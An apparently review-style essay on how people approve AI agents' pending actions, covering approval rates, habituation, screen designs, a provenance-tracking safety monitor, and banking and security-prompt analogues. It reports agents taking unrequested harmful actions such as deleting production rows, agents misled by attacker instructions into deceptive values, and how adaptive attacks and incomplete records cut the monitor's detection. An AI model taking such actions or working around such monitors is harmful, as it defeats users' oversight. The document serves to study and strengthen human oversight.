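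A reviewer should learn little from the fact that an explanation sounds reasonable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of staged actions are bad, and that a reasonable-sounding explanation accompanies 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. A reviewer who reads such an explanation should lower their estimate of the chance that the action is bad from 2% to only 1.9%. To be more useful, an explanation has to include details that would usually differ if the action were bad, such as the number of recipients or the invoice total.

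People may rely too much on an agent's plan because judging a plan is easier than checking what the agent did. A reviewer can use common sense to decide whether they would have done the task the same way, but checking the result means opening files and comparing details. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on the plan saves developers from following every step, but they can't tell from the plan alone where the agent departed from it.

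### What can a reason add?

Giving reasons on approval screens can still help, because the artifact often doesn't show why an action is necessary, and a reviewer who doesn't know may refuse something useful. In the study by Cao and colleagues, people were more than twice as likely to deny a permission they hadn't expected. An agent working on a long task may also need to do things its user wouldn't expect, such as deleting a temporary file that is blocking a build. A reason is helpful if it gets more of these necessary actions approved without letting more bad ones through.

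Hiding an agent's process isn't a reliable way to keep people from trusting it too much, because people also struggled when summaries gave too little context. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants found the specification hard to follow because it was so far removed from the agent's steps, and they went back to the full log more often than with the other formats.

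Participants praised the list of assumptions most, and two of them used it to find errors. One also preferred the specification because it showed what the agent hadn't been able to find, whereas the other summaries gave a sense of confidence "when there really wasn't any". A list of assumptions is useful because it shows the reviewer where the agent made choices that someone else might make differently. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price, and only two of the twelve participants in the first study noticed.

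Adding "so she can prepare for Thursday's meeting" to the request to email Dana would probably make it more persuasive but no safer. Adding "I assumed Dana needs the whole workbook, not just the summary sheet" would give the reviewer a reason to open the attachment. But an agent that mistook the workbook for the summary sheet couldn't flag its assumption, because it wouldn't have detected it.

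## How well do people judge a pending action when they see its exact contents?

People judge a pending action better when they see its exact contents, but they still miss many bad ones. Developers are often advised to show the exact action because an agent's own account can leave out what matters. In the largest test so far, people approving a coding agent's commands caught only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous ones. In a smaller study, where half the requests were bad, people caught 45% from a short description, 57% when the screen added the exact details, and 76% with the most informative screen. People probably do better when they expect trouble and when the screen also shows what the user originally allowed.

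### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's August announcement about its coding agent, describes a test of 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

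Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The later rate is close to the rate at which Claude Code's real users reject permission prompts of all kinds, about 3%. Part of the decline may be due to a change in which testers were left, since people who click through quickly probably see more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

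The experiment can't show how well people judge an exact command on its own, because Anthropic says only that it changed "the text of the prompt", not whether a description appeared beside the command. Claude Code's prompt normally includes the model's description as well as the command. If testers saw the dangerous command next to a leftover description such as "Run the test suite", the 13.6% partly measures how well a reassuring summary hides a problem, whereas without a description it measures how well people read commands.

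With this many testers, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 12% to 16%. It is harder to say how far the result applies outside the test. The testers weren't protecting their own files, so they had less reason to stop a destructive command than a developer whose own project was at risk. Some may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in the text and as developers in a chart caption, so it is unclear how many could easily read a shell command.

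The company was testing its own product, and it used the result to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe, but asks for more independent confirmation of a separate claim about attacks through hidden instructions. The result on human reviewers also needs independent confirmation, because nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment.

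Anthropic examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, a model judged that the agent had done serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Presumably the user, or one of the user's standing rules, had let those actions through. The figure covers only flagged sessions and doesn't show how many harmful actions people refused.

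### Why do people reject plans but approve commands?

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex. They may, but careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 commands are bad. A reviewer who rejects all 20, along with 10 good commands, approves 97%. So does someone who rejects 30 commands at random, but that person catches fewer than one of the bad commands on average.

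Plans and commands differ in several ways that could explain the gap. A plan is in ordinary language, and a user can reject it for reasons of taste. Users lose little by rejecting a plan because the work hasn't started, and rejection may just be how they ask for changes. A command arrives in the middle of the work, often as one of dozens, and usually carries out something the user has already agreed to. Most commands are also harmless, so even careful reviewers would approve most of them.

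A survey of 203 developers suggests that people mainly watch for departures from what they wanted. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% said they step in while an agent is working because it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said they step in because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings are easier to spot in a plan than in a single command, which rarely shows them.

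People who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. About half of the respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Of these, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, but this difference could be due to chance. The share who often approve an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

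Developers who inspect diffs were an exception. They were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that people who like to see exact changes look more closely at everything. One respondent wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it", so even people who already see the action may want it explained.

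These are self-reports from the 203 of 583 submissions that the researchers kept after filtering. They describe people's habits and don't show whether those habits led to mistakes. Approving a harmless type of command without close review may be a sensible use of time.

### Does practice make reviewers less careful?

The drop from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, the tendency to respond less to something after seeing it many times. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked code review over a longer period, following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from coding agents over about seven months. Each person had reviewed at least ten. Reviewers approved 27.9% of requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

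In the same projects, approvals of human-written requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' requests rose, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' requests didn't get smaller either. But the agents may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, because reviewers who had come to trust the agents would still inspect the code just as closely. The comments are weak evidence for habituation because people mostly comment on problems. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more often and comment less, whether the code has improved or the reviewer has stopped looking. Anthropic's experiment has an advantage here because every planted command was dangerous, so the right answer never changed.

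If repetition is the problem, fewer prompts should help, and many users have already reduced theirs. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still answer.

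Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared different numbers of prompts, though the experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of the number. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action accurately in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount.

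| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| A model handled some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| The person set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

People who saw fewer prompts approved more of the unrequested actions. Those who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test that. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so its higher approval rate needs confirming. Still, there was no sign that cutting the prompts from 18 to about 10 made people stricter, which may be because 18 is too few for fatigue to set in.

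Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and most of them probably didn't mind the call. Without that action, the group's approval rate for unrequested actions falls from 40% to 32%, which is still high for prompts that stated plainly what would happen.

### Four approval screens compared

The best evidence on what to display comes from Hossain and colleagues, who had 80 people approve or reject actions proposed by an agent. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, six on harmless requests and six on requests that broke a restriction the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

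The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact values in the tool call's fields. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, organized around the consequence of approving.

The researchers measured two rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of bad requests that people approve, or 100% minus the catch rate. The legitimate approval rate is the share of good requests they approve. Evaluating a screen requires both rates, because a screen that scared people into rejecting every request would have an unsafe approval rate of zero but would also block all the good requests.

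| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Description and exact fields | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Those, plus the user's restriction and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
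| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean more effort. People also understood the requests better as the screens improved, answering 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 81.7% with the consequence screen.

Unsafe approvals fell at every step, but only the larger differences are convincing. The adjusted difference between the log screen and the consequence screen was −7.9 percentage points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8). The consequence screen probably helps, but it may make no difference or slightly increase unsafe approvals.

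The 11.7-point difference between the description and the exact fields is just as uncertain, although it matters most for the common advice to show the real action. Hossain and colleagues give no interval for it. If every decision were independent, the interval would run from about −1 to 24 points in favor of the exact fields, and it should be wider because each person made several decisions. The same rough method gives an interval of about 10 to 35 points for the 22.5-point difference between the description and the log screen, so that difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

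The log screen added both the log and the user's restriction, so nobody can tell which helped more. The restriction may account for much of the gain. The two simpler screens didn't show it, and a reviewer who doesn't know that the user said "summary totals only" has little reason to stop a file of invoice rows. Repeating one sentence from the user also takes far less work than building a log. In practice, the reviewer often wrote the restriction, so showing it could help less if they remember it.

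Better screens took more time and led people to reject more good actions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are bad and people behave as they did in the study. With the short description, reviewers would approve 11 bad actions and reject about 82 good ones. With the consequence screen, they would approve about 5 bad actions and reject about 139 good ones, or roughly nine more good actions rejected for each additional bad one caught. If every decision took the median time, reviewing all 1,000 actions would take over nine hours instead of four and a half. The extra time and rejections could be well worth it for payments, but probably not for routine file edits.

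People wouldn't behave exactly this way outside the study, though. Half the requests were bad, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, and they made only 12 decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, one prompt per session was dangerous. That difference may explain much of the gap between the 13.6% its testers caught and the 57% that participants here caught when they saw the exact fields. The participants were also unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the analysis wasn't planned in advance.

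In this study, people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely as the screens improved. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right. Zero is perfect, and always answering "50% sure" would score 0.25. The score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the consequence screen. This result is more encouraging than the study of Magentic-UI, where a better interface made people more confident in the wrong answers they approved.

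### Problems that the action itself doesn't show

Hossain and colleagues distinguish between local violations, which are visible in the request (such as a transfer to someone the user has ruled out), and cumulative violations, which reviewers can see only by connecting the request to earlier steps. Their invoice example is cumulative because only the history shows that report.csv contains raw invoice rows.

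Reviewers who see the exact fields can therefore catch a wrong recipient but not a file with the wrong origin. The extra recipients on Dana's email are close to a local violation, since the mailing list's address is in the "Cc" field. The salary sheet is in between, because it is part of the artifact but the tool call contains only its filename.

Their consequence screen, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four design principles:

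- It repeats the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
- It displays the exact tool, file and recipient, as recorded by software outside the agent, and the software checks again if any of them changes after the review.
- It combines the pending action and the relevant history in one statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", placed just above the approval buttons.
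- It links each statement to the recorded events that support it, and marks any missing evidence as missing.

The statement describes the effect but does not label it a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare that effect with the restriction. This also kept the experiment fair, because a warning label would have given one group an answer that the others had to find themselves.

People approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with this screen and 29 of 80 with the log. They approved 7 of 40 local violations with the screen and 10 of 40 with the log. The screen seemed to help in long tasks of 12 steps, where people approved 13 of 60 bad requests with it and 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either one. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, so the researchers suggest adding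 a small diagram or a step-by-step account in these cases. These groups of requests overlap and are too small to support firm conclusions.

### The program that writes the consequence

Every consequence statement in the user study was correct, but in a real product software has to work out the consequence, and the reviewer will never see a violation that the software misses. The researchers therefore built a monitor and tested it separately.

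The monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and ignores what the agent says about them. It also keeps track of where each file came from. When an agent writes a new file from several inputs, the monitor assumes that the new file may contain material from all of them:

origins of the new file ⊇ origins of input 1 ∪ origins of input 2 ∪ … ∪ origins of input *k*

A new file inherits every source of every input. If the agent read the raw invoices before it wrote report.csv, the report keeps the raw invoices among its origins, even if the agent copied only the totals. This rule is cautious and could cause false alarms without further evidence about what the agent copied. Before each important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's policy and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when part of the record is missing, so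 that missing evidence isn't mistaken for safety.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction and 120 where it wasn't. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It detected 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. It raised 5 false alarms at the 120 points without a violation.

Most of this ability depends on remembering earlier steps. When the researchers removed the links between files, the monitor found 60% of cumulative violations, and when they removed all its memory of the task, it found 20%. Without the user's policy, it found 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for that policy. Attacks adapted to the monitor reduced detection of cumulative violations to 75%, and an incomplete record of the agent's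 actions reduced it to 64%.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 240 runs under attack, two small models carried out 110 prohibited actions without the monitor and 13 with it. The number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206 of 240. But when the record was incomplete, blocking every "unknown" reduced completion to 76.7%.

Half the test cases were violations, which makes these results look better than they would in everyday use. If 20 of 1,000 actions were violations, the same rates would produce about 18 correct alarms and 41 false ones. The test cases were also scripted variants of only 24 scenarios. The monitor needs a policy that lists what the agent may use, whom it may contact and which outcomes the user forbids, and few people would write one before asking an agent to send an email.

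### When people can't read what they approve

For some actions, seeing the exact contents barely helps most people. For example, cryptocurrency wallet users authorize a transaction by signing a request that may contain little except codes and technical fields. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026), 30 people, most of them experienced, viewed eight such requests on simulated screens from a popular wallet. They signed the phishing request 40% of the time and an ordinary request to spend a limited amount 43% of the time. They also signed a request for unlimited spending 40% of the time, though they rated it the riskiest of the eight.

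People checked the details they could understand. In a separate survey of 50 users, 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient, but few said they check technical details such as the expiry date. Almost two thirds said they mainly trust a familiar wallet or brand.

Qin and Duan then built a tool that decodes each request and explains it in plain language with warnings about risk. In an experiment with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those with an ordinary wallet screen, and found the task less demanding. This is the nearest comparison of a hard-to-read artifact with a readable account of it. But the tool produced its explanations by parsing the request's fields, so the result supports good renderings of a request more than it supports model-written summaries.

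### Checking a bank transfer before confirming it

Banks have for many years asked customers to check the exact details of a transfer. A typical system sends a text message with the amount, the destination account and a code, which the customer enters on the bank's website to confirm. If malicious software on the customer's computer has changed the account number, the customer is supposed to notice the wrong number in the message. This should be easier than checking an agent's action, because the message is short and the customer has just typed the correct number.

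AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) tested such a system in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010) later reported in *Display Security for Online Transactions* that 21% of people failed to notice when half the digits in the account number had changed. When only one of eight digits had changed, 61% of the altered payments went through. The researchers concluded that people can't reliably compare long strings of digits, and that doing it for every payment becomes tedious. They proposed having the phone make the comparison.

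In a later test, reported in *Towards a Virtual Bank for Evaluating Security Aspects*, Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016) altered 33 payments at an imitation bank. Participants stopped 23 and authorized 10. They seemed more attentive after catching an attack, although the numbers are small. If that effect is real, an occasional harmless test could keep reviewers alert.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, tested reading payment details aloud as well as displaying them. Of ten students, seven missed a one-digit change with the display alone, and four missed one when they also heard the number. The students always used the speaking version second, so practice or having already caught a change may have helped them. In a larger online experiment, 12% of paid participants noticed an altered payment with the display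 alone, and 33% noticed it with both display and speech.

The online participants did much worse than people in the other bank tests, even though many saw changes to several digits. After throwing out more than 80% of the 2,249 submissions for problems such as wrong entries, the researchers still suspected that many participants had accepted everything to finish quickly and get paid. The 12% is close to the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, which also paid people to work on something that wasn't their own. Some of Anthropic's testers may have rushed for the same reason, and developers working on their own projects could do better.

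But people don't always pay attention when real money is at stake, either. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Banking app prompt contained clear warnings that transaction was a scam* (2026) describes a New Zealand man who thought he was confirming a payment from someone buying an item he had advertised. The prompt in his banking app showed that he was paying an overseas merchant in a foreign currency, but he approved it without reading it and lost $4,112. The ombudsman found that he hadn't taken reasonable care, so the bank didn't have to reimburse him. He already believed a false story when the exact details appeared, much like a reviewer who has just read a reassuring summary.

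Some German banks confirm payments in a way that depends less on the customer's attention. The customer enters the payment details a second time on a separate device, which uses them to calculate the confirmation code. If the bank has received different details, the code doesn't match and the payment stops. A careless customer is more likely to block a good payment than to approve an altered one. To check an agent's action this way, the reviewer would need to enter the details from a source other than the agent's request, such as the amount on an invoice. That would be too slow for most actions, but reasonable for a large payment to a new account.

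### The comparison that is still missing

No study seems to have compared real agent summaries, including wrong ones, with the artifact alone and with both together. Hossain and colleagues come closest, but all their screens with exact fields also had other information, and they didn't test misleading descriptions. They call an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries a "necessary next study". In Yan's experiment, every description was accurate, and participants saw the technical details only if they clicked for more information. Anthropic hasn't said whether it showed its testers both a summary and a command.

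The existing figures give a rough idea of how many problems a summary would have to mention for reviewers to catch more than they do by reading the action directly. If reviewers catch 13.6% of problems by direct reading, as in Anthropic's experiment, and act on 90% of the problems a summary states, the summary would need to mention only about 15% of problems to do better. If they catch 57% by direct reading, as people did from the exact fields in the four-screen study, it would need to mention about 63%.

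A response rate of 90% is probably too optimistic. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action refused only 60% of the unrequested ones, although the prompt always stated what the assistant would do. Some of them didn't object to those actions. But if reviewers acted on only 60% of stated problems, a summary would have to mention about 95% of them to beat the 57%. Someone who has stopped reading commands after 50 prompts may also have stopped reading summaries. If the response rate falls as low as the catch rate from direct reading, even a summary that mentions every problem can't do better than reading the artifact.

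## How can a screen show the exact change and its risky fields?

The most dependable way to show an action is to have fixed code build the display from the action's own fields. The code can also look up what those fields refer to, such as the members of a mailing list, and mark anything unusual. The screen describes the action correctly even if the model has misunderstood the task. The software runs the action only if it still matches what the reviewer approved.

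Marking risky fields helps people notice them, but the effect can fade. In one experiment, people who had seen the same highlighted field many times were hardly better at noticing a change in it than people who saw no highlighting. Marks can also draw attention away from problems elsewhere on the screen.

### Building the screen from the action's fields

Fixed code can produce the screen and enforce the decision in six steps:

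1. Read the fields of the tool call that will run, ignoring the chat and the model's description.
2. Look up what names and codes refer to. A mailing list becomes a number of people, a supplier's name becomes a bank account, and a file becomes a list of its contents.
3. Display every field that could have consequences, including missing ones, such as a deletion with no limit on which records it applies to.
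4. Compare the values with rules and past records, and mark unusual ones, such as a recipient outside the company, a payee the company has never paid, a large amount or a deletion.
5. When the reviewer approves, store a code calculated from the exact values on the screen.
6. Calculate the code again just before the action runs. If it has changed, cancel the approval and ask again.

The code has to look up each fact in the system that holds it, such as the mail server for the members of a list. If the code displays a number the agent supplied, that number is no more reliable than a summary.

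The main drawback of this approach is that developers have to write separate lookups for each kind of action. When an agent uses a tool that the code doesn't recognize, the safest fallback is to print all the fields, even if they are hard to read. The model's description would be a worse choice because it is the least reliable account of an action, and these actions are the least familiar.

The model still fills in the values, so a value can be misleading even when the labels are right. An agent following an attacker's instructions could attach a file named "Approved by legal" or use an address with a zero in place of the letter O. The screen should keep its own labels visually separate from the values, show full addresses as well as names, and keep the recipients in view even when the message is long.

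### Dana's email, field by field

With these steps, the approval screen for Dana's email might look like this:

| Field | What the code displays | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| To | Dana, with her full address | None |
| Cc | The mailing list's address, 340 people | Large group |
| Subject | Q3 figures | None |
| Message | The full text | None |
| Attachment | Q3 workbook, 3 sheets: Summary, Regions, Salaries | Possible pay data |

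The reviewer can now see both problems without opening the workbook. One simple rule marks any message to more than 20 people, and another marks sheet names that contain words such as "salary" or "payroll".

Rules like these are easy to defeat by accident. If the salary sheet were called "Sheet3", the second rule would miss it, although the reviewer might still ask why a summary has three sheets. If the salaries were in hidden columns of the Summary sheet, neither the rule nor the list of sheets would reveal them. Checking the column headings would catch more cases, as would checking for a confidentiality label the company had already attached to the file.

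The code also can't detect that the user wanted to send only the summary. It can print the user's original request above the fields, but the reviewer has to compare the two. The best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues showed the user's restriction in the same way.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Its November 2025 version recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks, and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. The Model Context Protocol (2024) had the same wording a year earlier. The March 2025 version adds that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call.

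These are recommendations, so an application can follow the standard without showing the inputs. Showing them would only partly solve the problem with Dana's email, because the inputs alone don't reveal the 340 people or the salary sheet.

### Which fields matter for other actions?

The consequential fields depend on the kind of action. The table suggests a starting point for four common ones.

| Action | Fields to display | Facts to look up | Values to mark |
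|---|---|---|---|
| Email | All recipients including Bcc, the reply address, subject, message, attachments and links | Size of mailing lists, contents of attachments, who can open the links | Outside recipients, large groups, first-time recipients |
| Payment | Payee, account number, amount, currency, date, whether it repeats | Who owns the account, past payments, the matching invoice | New payee, changed account, unusually large amount |
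| File sharing | File or folder, who gains access, what they can do with it, when access ends | Number of files in the folder, members of each group | Links that anyone can open, outside users, permission to edit or reshare |
| Database change | Database, table, operation, rule for choosing records, old and new values | Number of matching records, other records that would change with them, latest backup | Live customer data, deletion, no rule limiting the records |

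People tend to recognize a payee's name, but the account number determines where the money goes. In the bank experiments, people were poor at comparing long numbers, so the screen should do the comparison for them. "Account changed since the last payment on May 3" is much easier to act on than 18 digits.

If an agent shares a folder that contains four harmless files, the new users may also be able to open anything added to it after the approval. The screen should show this, because a list of the four files would make the change look smaller than it is.

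### Tying the approval to exact values

An approval is of little use if the agent can change the action afterwards. One way to prevent this is to calculate a hash, a short code that a program derives from data of any length. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash. For Dana's email, the software would store

*h* = H(recipients, subject, message, attachment contents)

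when the reviewer approves. Just before sending, it calculates the hash again from the current values and sends the email only if the result is still *h*. If an agent changes a payment from €1,200 to €12,000 after approval, the hashes won't match and the payment stops.

The hash has to cover an attachment's contents, not just its name, or the agent could replace the file with another of the same name. Each approval should also work only once, so that the agent can't repeat a payment. If the hashed data includes the current time, the hash will keep changing, and the reviewer will have to approve the same action again and again. Whether to include a mailing list's members is harder to decide. Asking for approval again because one person joined would be annoying, but the reviewer should know if the list grows from 340 people to 3,000.

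European payment rules apply the same principle. For online payments that need strong authentication, the bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee. This protects against changes after approval, but it doesn't stop a customer from approving the wrong payment, as the man in New Zealand did.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user authorize an agent's purchases by signing a mandate, a tamper-evident record of what the agent may buy. The user can sign for an exact basket and price, which is much like approving a staged action, or set conditions in advance and let the agent choose. A user who signs for "running shoes under €120" has agreed to a price limit but hasn't seen the seller, the delivery date or the return policy. The signature proves that the user agreed to the conditions,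 but the agent decides any details the conditions leave out.

### Do people notice a marked field?

The best evidence on highlighting comes from security prompts. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues recruited people online to try out three games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which showed a fake Windows prompt to install software. The prompt listed the publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". In all, 2,277 people each saw one of twelve versions of the prompt.

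Without emphasis on the publisher, 61% of people installed the fake software and 63% installed the genuine software, so the misspelled name made almost no difference. Yellow text on a black background reduced installations of the fake to 39%, with little change for the genuine one. Designs that also made people wait or do something with the publisher's name before installing reduced installations of the fake a little further.

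A separate experiment with 872 people tested the effect of repetition. Participants repeatedly dismissed the same prompt, while the emphasized field showed how many they had dismissed. Then the field changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The last column of the table shows how many people followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

| Design | Installed the fake | Installed the genuine software | Noticed the change after repetition |
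|---|---|---|---|
| No emphasis | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 37 of 94 (39%) | 71 of 110 (65%) | 15% |
| Animated highlight and a short wait | 30 of 96 (31%) | 56 of 94 (60%) | 59% |
| Moving the mouse across the field | 31 of 86 (36%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 58% |
| Retyping the field | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) | 74% |

The plain highlight had worked well the first time people saw it, but it was practically useless after repetition. The difference in how many prompts people saw doesn't explain the result. People with the two simplest designs saw more prompts because they could click faster, but other groups with the same designs saw only 22 prompts before the change and did about as badly.

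The highlight was always there and never pointed to anything useful during the repetitions, so people had good reason to ignore it. Reviewers could also come to ignore a highlight that always appears on the recipient in an approval screen. Highlighting only unusual recipients might work better because the highlight would be rare, but the experiment didn't test that.

In a 2014 follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of repetitions. Without emphasis, the share of people who noticed the change fell to about a third of its starting level, but it didn't fall with the two designs that made people interact with the text.

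Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Replication*, with less encouraging results. After 20 prompts instead of one, the share of people who noticed fell from 28% to 15% with no emphasis, and from 55% to 37% when they had to move the mouse across the text. Even after 20 prompts, requiring the mouse movement more than doubled the share who noticed.

Busse and colleagues then ran a version with 1,236 people in which some could earn up to 50 cents but would lose it all if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. Having money at stake lowered the share of wrong decisions by 12 to 14 percentage points. Seeing 20 prompts beforehand raised that share by 16 points with the ordinary prompt, but by only about one point with the mouse movement. The mouse movement worked better here than in the direct repeat, but in both experiments answering prompts was people's main task,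 while reviewers usually have other work to get back to.

In the 2013 study, the mouse movement added three to four seconds even after practice, which would be about three minutes a day for someone who approves 50 actions. That delay would be irritating for routine file edits but reasonable for large payments. For Dana's email, the screen could ask the reviewer to type the number of recipients, 340, before sending, which would make it hard to miss that the email isn't going only to Dana.

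### What happens to the fields without a mark?

A reviewer may deal with a warning beside the mailing list and never look at the attachment. Evidence, mostly from other tasks, suggests that flagging one item can lead people to miss others.

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, gave people without medical training a short lesson and then asked them to look for cancers in breast X-rays. On some images, a red box marked a suspicious area. People missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place, more when there was no box, and the most when the box was somewhere else.

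A mild warning that the boxes could be wrong made no difference. When half the images contained a cancer, a strong warning to ignore the boxes reduced missed cancers if the box was misplaced and didn't increase them if it was right. When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. Bad actions are usually rare too, so a notice that "marks may be incomplete" probably won't help much on an approval screen.

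Showing the boxes only after people have searched the image themselves may work better. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared this with showing the boxes from the start. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, without more false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the boxes were there from the start.

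The same shift in attention may occur when people correct text. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) tested transcripts that highlighted words with low confidence scores from the speech recognition software. The odds that people changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was highlighted. Yet the transcripts were no more accurate than those corrected without highlighting. People may have spent less effort on the other errors, or the highlighted errors may have been obvious ones that they would have corrected anyway. Ten participants found the highlighting irritating, and seven said they came to ignore it.

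Code review is closer to approving an agent's work. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted faults. It compares 24 reviews that started from a review by ChatGPT with 24 that developers did without help. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They found a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as developers working alone, although ChatGPT had already pointed out an average of 42%. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers without help.

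So the comments seem to have replaced the developers' own search. When the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted fault, developers usually kept all its findings. Today's models would find more faults than ChatGPT did in 2024, but any fault they missed could be just as hard for the developer to find. The researchers suggest showing the automated review only after people have finished their own.

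Highlighting can still produce a net gain when the marks are good. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people model-written answers about a fictional company's documents, some with planted errors, and tested them on what the documents said. Participants answered 78.1% of questions correctly without highlighting and 84.4% when suspicious sentences were highlighted. They scored 87.5% when contradicted and unsupported sentences had separate colors, and 86.9% when each mark also had a written explanation. The explanations therefore did not measurably help, although participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful.

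The marks in that experiment came from a model that classified 96.5% of sentences correctly. In a later test, Kamei and colleagues deliberately mislabeled half of the answers. People answered 78.6% of questions correctly for the mislabeled answers and 90.0% for the others. The two sets contained different questions, so the wrong labels may not account for the whole difference.

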